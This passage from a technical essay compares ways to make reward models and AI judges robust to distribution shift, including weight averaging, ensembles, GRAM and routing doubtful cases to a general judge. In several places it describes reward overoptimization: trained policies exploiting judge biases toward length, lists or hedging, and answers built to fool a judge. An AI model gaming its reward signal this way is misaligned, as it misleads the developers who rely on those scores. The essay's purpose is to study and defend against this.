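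Neither study trained a language model against a prompted general judge, so it is unclear whether accuracy predicts training results better or worse for general judges than for specialized reward models. Ye and Benton's results suggest caution about relying on accuracy for either type. They measured how well each proxy agreed with the expert on the model's current answers, which is a much more relevant test than a fixed benchmark. Among similar proxies, those that agreed more with the expert usually gave better results. Yet in some later rounds, the expert's grades fell during training even though the proxy's scores were still positively correlated with them.

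## Combining general and specialized judgment

Developers can combine a general judge with a specialized one. In the mixture formula for fixed and fitted weights, error is lowest between the two extremes, so moving only part of the way toward the local data should beat both. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues saw this pattern when estimating how strongly each stimulus had affected the signal in simulated brain scans. Full regression estimates all the effects together, while a cruder method estimates them one at a time. Shrinking the regression estimates partway toward the cruder ones gave smaller errors than either method alone.

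The mixture formula assumes that the errors in the fitted weights average out to zero. Distribution shift can break that assumption, because a reward model may be consistently wrong about new cases, possibly in the same way as the general judge. Let E_S and E_G be the mean squared errors of the specialized and general judges' scores, and let C be the average product of their errors. If the specialized judge gets a share w, the combined error is

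w²E_S + (1 − w)²E_G + 2w(1 − w)C.

Let E_S and E_G be the mean squared errors of the specialized and general judges, and let C be the average product of their errors. A weighted average of their scores can beat both judges only if C is smaller than both E_S and E_G. Suppose E_S is .12 and E_G is .08. If the errors are unrelated, C is 0 and the best mixture has an error of .048. If C is .04, its error rises to .067, and if C is .08, no mixture improves on the general judge. Mixing also can't remove a bias that both judges share equally, such as overrating long answers.

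### Averaging a model before and after fine-tuning

The clearest test of a halfway position comes from image recognition. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. It can classify a photograph without further training by matching it to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged every weight in the original model with its fine-tuned counterpart:

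averaged weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight.

The method is called WiSE-FT. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, final layer only | 85.2% | 72.6% |
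| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Halfway average, final layer only | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Halfway average, all layers | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all the layers gained almost ten points on ImageNet but lost almost five on the shifted sets. An equal average of the weights from before and after fine-tuning beat both models on both measures. When only the final layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Averaging in that case also beat both models on the shifted sets, but it lost 1.5 points on ImageNet.

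Averaging all the layers works only because the two models share a starting point. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing the squared distance from the original weights during training, but no penalty strength matched the best averages.

The original model doesn't have to be good at the new task for averaging to help. On two collections of satellite and wildlife images, CLIP started with less than 30% accuracy, but averaging it with the fine-tuned model still did better under distribution shift than the fine-tuned model alone.

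Wortsman and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Their method should carry over most easily to generative reward models, since the same language model can give verdicts before and after training. A scalar reward model isn't usable before training, because its output layer starts out random.

### Keeping the language-modeling task

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, used the language model's original task to protect its features during reward training. They kept the output layer that predicts the next token and added a second output layer for the reward. Both layers read the same features, and training minimizes

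(1 − λ) × preference loss + λ × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the text-generation loss is low when the model gives the chosen answer a high probability. Training updates all the weights, so the features can adapt to the preferences, but they must also remain useful for generating text.

The next table shows accuracy for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench test uses human preferences between chatbot answers.

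| Training method | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With text generation | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text generation | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

On both unfamiliar tests, the model trained with text generation on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000. The benefit was larger with less training data, as shrinkage theory predicts. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, adding the text-generation loss raised the average RewardBench score by 10.1 points after training on 40,000 pairs and by 3.2 points after training on 400,000.

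Freezing the features completely gave the worst results on every test. Frozen features had done better in Kumar and colleagues' image experiments, but Yang and colleagues conclude that Gemma's pretrained features needed some adjustment before they were good enough for judging preferences.

The method is less dependable than these results suggest. When Wang and colleagues tried it on two Llama models in *GRAM*, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 72.8% to 71.2%. *HARVE* (2026) describes a test in which eight open reward models compared good answers with versions altered to exploit a judge's weaknesses. One of them, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, appears to come from the same line of work as Yang and colleagues' method. This model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time in a category called hedge stripping.

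### Broad training before preference data

In GRAM, Wang and colleagues put the general training first. A language model first learns to write two different answers to each prompt, using pairs of answers without preference labels. It then trains on labeled pairs to pick the better answer. The first stage teaches the model what answers to a prompt look like and how they can differ, so it only has to learn from the labels which differences people prefer.

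They trained Llama models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, hiding the labels during the first stage. These are the results with 8 billion parameters.

| Judge | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | – | 84.6% | 90.6% |

GRAM scored about five points higher than the ordinary generative model on both unfamiliar tests and did better on familiar cases. It roughly matched GPT-4o on RewardBench but trailed it by five points on HHH-Alignment.

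The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small chance ε of being wrong. If d is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two verdicts, the loss becomes

−log σ(d) + εd.

With ε = .1, the value Wang and colleagues used, this loss is lowest when d is log 9, or about 2.2. Widening the gap further raises this loss, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling slightly. Adding label smoothing to the ordinary generative model changed its two out-of-distribution scores by less than a point, so the first stage probably accounts for most of GRAM's gain.

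Another experiment suggests that unlabeled answers can be useful. Wang and colleagues trained judges of summaries on 5,000 labeled pairs and varied the 100,000 unlabeled pairs used in the first stage.

| First stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General pairs, no summaries | 67.4% |
| General pairs, some summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

A developer entering a new domain can often collect prompts and answers long before collecting preferences. Even unrelated pairs helped here, but pairs from the new domain helped more.

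### Averaging several reward models

Another way to reduce variance is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which is called an ensemble. If M models each have a mean squared error of E, and the average product of two models' errors is C, the error of their average is

C + (E − C)/M.

Averaging more models reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If five models each have an expected squared error of 1, averaging them lowers it to 0.36 when the covariance between their errors is 0.2, but only to 0.84 when the covariance is 0.8.

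*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. All five were trained from the same pretrained model on the same data, and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

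A larger reward model supplied the true scores, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately reversed, the ensembles improved the results of best-of-n sampling by up to about 75%. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement avoided it for up to 12,500 answers per question. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

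Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. The resulting 25 reward models per size and task let them separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning.

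The 25 models were almost equally accurate in-distribution. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining agreed more, partly because they made the same mistakes, giving high ratings to answers that the other models rated much lower.

As a result, ensembles with varied pretraining worked better. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the largest models produced these win rates against the starting model's summaries, as measured by a larger reward model.

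| Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Even with varied pretraining, all members of the ensemble shared some errors. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. A penalty for disagreement can't stop such changes if every reward model scores them highly. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from their training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

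A prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on the preference data, detected more overoptimization than a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. An evaluator trained on the same data as the judge can miss the same errors. This is a reason for some caution about Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning results, because their reference model and reward models were trained on the same data.

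Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) averaged the models' weights instead, which leaves only one model to run. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and the starting checkpoint. They also trained the output layer first to limit damage to the pretrained features. On a summarization task, a language model trained against the averaged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

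Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights keeps what the runs learned in common and weakens what each one memorized separately, such as mislabeled pairs. An ensemble that averages scores would keep more of those memorized mistakes. However, averaging weights also keeps any shortcut that every run learned. Because WARM averages only specialized judges, it offers less protection against a bias in the preference data than WiSE-FT, which averages a specialized model with the general one it came from.

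*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) pursues the same goal by training several groups of layers inside one reward model and then merging them using learned weights. Fu and Xue report higher accuracy and less overoptimization than with an ordinary reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) summarizes the literature much as Eisenstein and colleagues do: ensembles and weight averaging help under distribution shift but leave blind spots that a language model can exploit.

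### Sending doubtful cases to a general judge

A developer can also keep both judges and choose between them for each case. Huang and colleagues ran a specialized judge on every case, then sent GPT-4 the half on which that judge was least confident. This halved the cost of using GPT-4.

The method measures confidence from the probabilities that the judge gives to possible next tokens while writing its verdict. The judge is confident if nearly all the probability is on a few tokens. The method then subtracts the same measure for the language model before fine-tuning, to isolate the confidence that came from training on judgments.

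Over four tests, the combination averaged 77.5% accuracy with JudgeLM as the specialized judge and 77.2% with Auto-J, close to the 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. But sending any half of the cases to a better judge would raise accuracy, so the useful baseline is sending a random half, for which accuracy should be midway between the two judges'. The table shows this baseline for the three tests that compare answers in general.

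| Specialized judge and test | Judge alone | GPT-4 alone | Random half to GPT-4 (calculated) | Least confident half to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM on its own test | 82.4% | 84.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| JudgeLM on PandaLM's test | 68.2% | 75.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% |
| JudgeLM on Auto-J's test | 45.3% | 56.9% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Auto-J on its own test | 53.6% | 56.9% | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Auto-J on JudgeLM's test | 77.8% | 84.2% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
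| Auto-J on PandaLM's test | 72.2% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 76.3% |

Selecting cases by confidence scored 0.1 to 3.1 points higher than selecting them at random. In three of the six rows, the combination beat GPT-4 alone, so the specialized judge was probably better than GPT-4 on some of the cases it kept.

The fourth test, on safety, seems to show a much larger benefit, but its figures are inconsistent. Auto-J was right on 82.1% of the half of the examples where it was more confident. If the combined result used the same split, it could not exceed 91.0% even if GPT-4 made no mistakes on the other half, yet Huang and colleagues report 93.9%.

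Routing relies on a specialized judge being less confident when it is wrong, including on unfamiliar cases. The evidence partly supports this. JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the half of PandaLM's test where it was most confident, compared with 67.5% of a random half. On Auto-J's test, the figures were 56.3% and 43.3%. Confidence therefore helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones even outside JudgeLM's own test. But JudgeLM was still wrong on 44% of the half of Auto-J's test where it was most confident. A rule that always keeps the most confident half would leave those cases to JudgeLM, even if the shift were so large that GPT-4 should judge nearly everything.

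Wortsman and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in image classification. Their fine-tuned classifier was more confident than the original CLIP on ImageNet, while CLIP was more confident on the shifted test sets. When the two models disagreed on shifted images, their average usually matched CLIP's prediction, except on the new test set built to resemble ImageNet. Averaging therefore gave the better model more influence without a separate routing rule.

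A judge that relies on a shortcut can also be confidently wrong. In the earlier example of a straight-line model of length, the score rises by one point from 0 to 100 words and by another from 100 to 200, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the longer answer a 73% chance of being better in both ranges. In the second range the longer answer is always worse, but confidence routing would not detect the difference. Huang and colleagues did not report routing results for LLMBar's polished but wrong answers, where this kind of failure is most likely.

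Optimization makes such confident mistakes by the specialized judge more common. A developer could also send a random sample of high-scoring answers to the general judge to catch them.

### What developers disclose

Technical reports from AI developers describe several such combinations. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model trained on both preference judgments and general instructions. It writes criteria for each question, critiques the answers and scores them. DeepSeek runs it many times, uses a separate scalar model to pick out the more reliable evaluations, and combines their scores.

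Moonshot AI divided the judging by type of task when it trained its language model Kimi K2, according to its 2025 technical report. Programs checked answers where they could, as in much of math and code. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 itself compared answers using rubrics. Some rubrics covered general values, some were meant to prevent known ways of gaming the judge, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first used preference data to train the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge with fresh answers to tasks that programs could check, so the judge's training data partly kept up with the shift.

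DeepSeek also reports limiting its use of trained reward models. In the final reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, it used preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked overoptimization.

These reports show which combinations developers consider practical, but they are weak evidence about which part helps under distribution shift. Kimi K2's judge combines preference training, rubrics and continual updates, so its final performance doesn't show how much each contributed.

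### Choosing how far to specialize

Developers usually test a reward model on a random sample of preference pairs held out from training. As Friedman warned about cross-validation, such a sample contains no shifted cases, so it favors more specialization than is best for a mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases.

The earlier example with two predictors shows how large the mistake can be. Choosing the mix on a random hold-out would give 94% to the fitted weights and 6% to the fixed ones. The table compares that split with the best one for different shares of shifted cases.

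| Share of cases shifted | Best share on fitted weights | Loss with the best share | Loss with the random hold-out's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .94 | .0023 | .0023 |
| 10% | .76 | .0108 | .0129 |
| 50% | .49 | .0305 | .0553 |
| 100% | .40 | .0482 | .1082 |

Wortsman and colleagues had the same problem when choosing a learning rate. Raising it from a very low to a moderate value improved accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but reduced accuracy on the shifted sets by 8. Two other learning rates differed by at most 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have had almost no reason to prefer the better one.

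A more suitable procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the share of shifted cases, s, from a sample of the prompts and answers that the judge will actually see. If there are no real users yet, try a low and a high estimate.
2. Hold out a whole domain, such as code, or every answer from the newest model, in addition to a random sample. Choose whichever resembles the expected shift. If the standard of quality will change, people who know the new standard need to label these cases.
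3. Train the specialized judge without the held-out group and test several degrees of specialization. With weight averaging, this means trying values of α between 0 and 1, which requires no further training. With routing, it means varying the share of cases sent to the general judge.
4. Choose the setting with the highest value of (1 − s) × accuracy on the random sample + s × accuracy on the shifted group.

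The last step extends the break-even share from choosing between two judges to choosing among many mixtures of them. If mistakes on unfamiliar cases do more harm, the term for those mistakes should get more weight.

The shifted group also needs enough labels. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.5 points. Testing every setting on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because the settings will agree on many of them. If the settings still score too closely to tell apart, an even split is a sensible default for weight averaging. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when a developer knows nothing about the new domain, and it was close to the best value in most of their experiments.

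Testing on one held-out domain may mislead, since a judge that does well on code may still fail on medical questions. Developers can repeat the test with a different domain left out each time. They should also keep one shifted group for a final check, because the setting that does best on the others will have done so partly by luck. If the judge will guide reinforcement learning, the final check should include answers from partway through that training, since the answers will keep changing after the developer chooses a setting.
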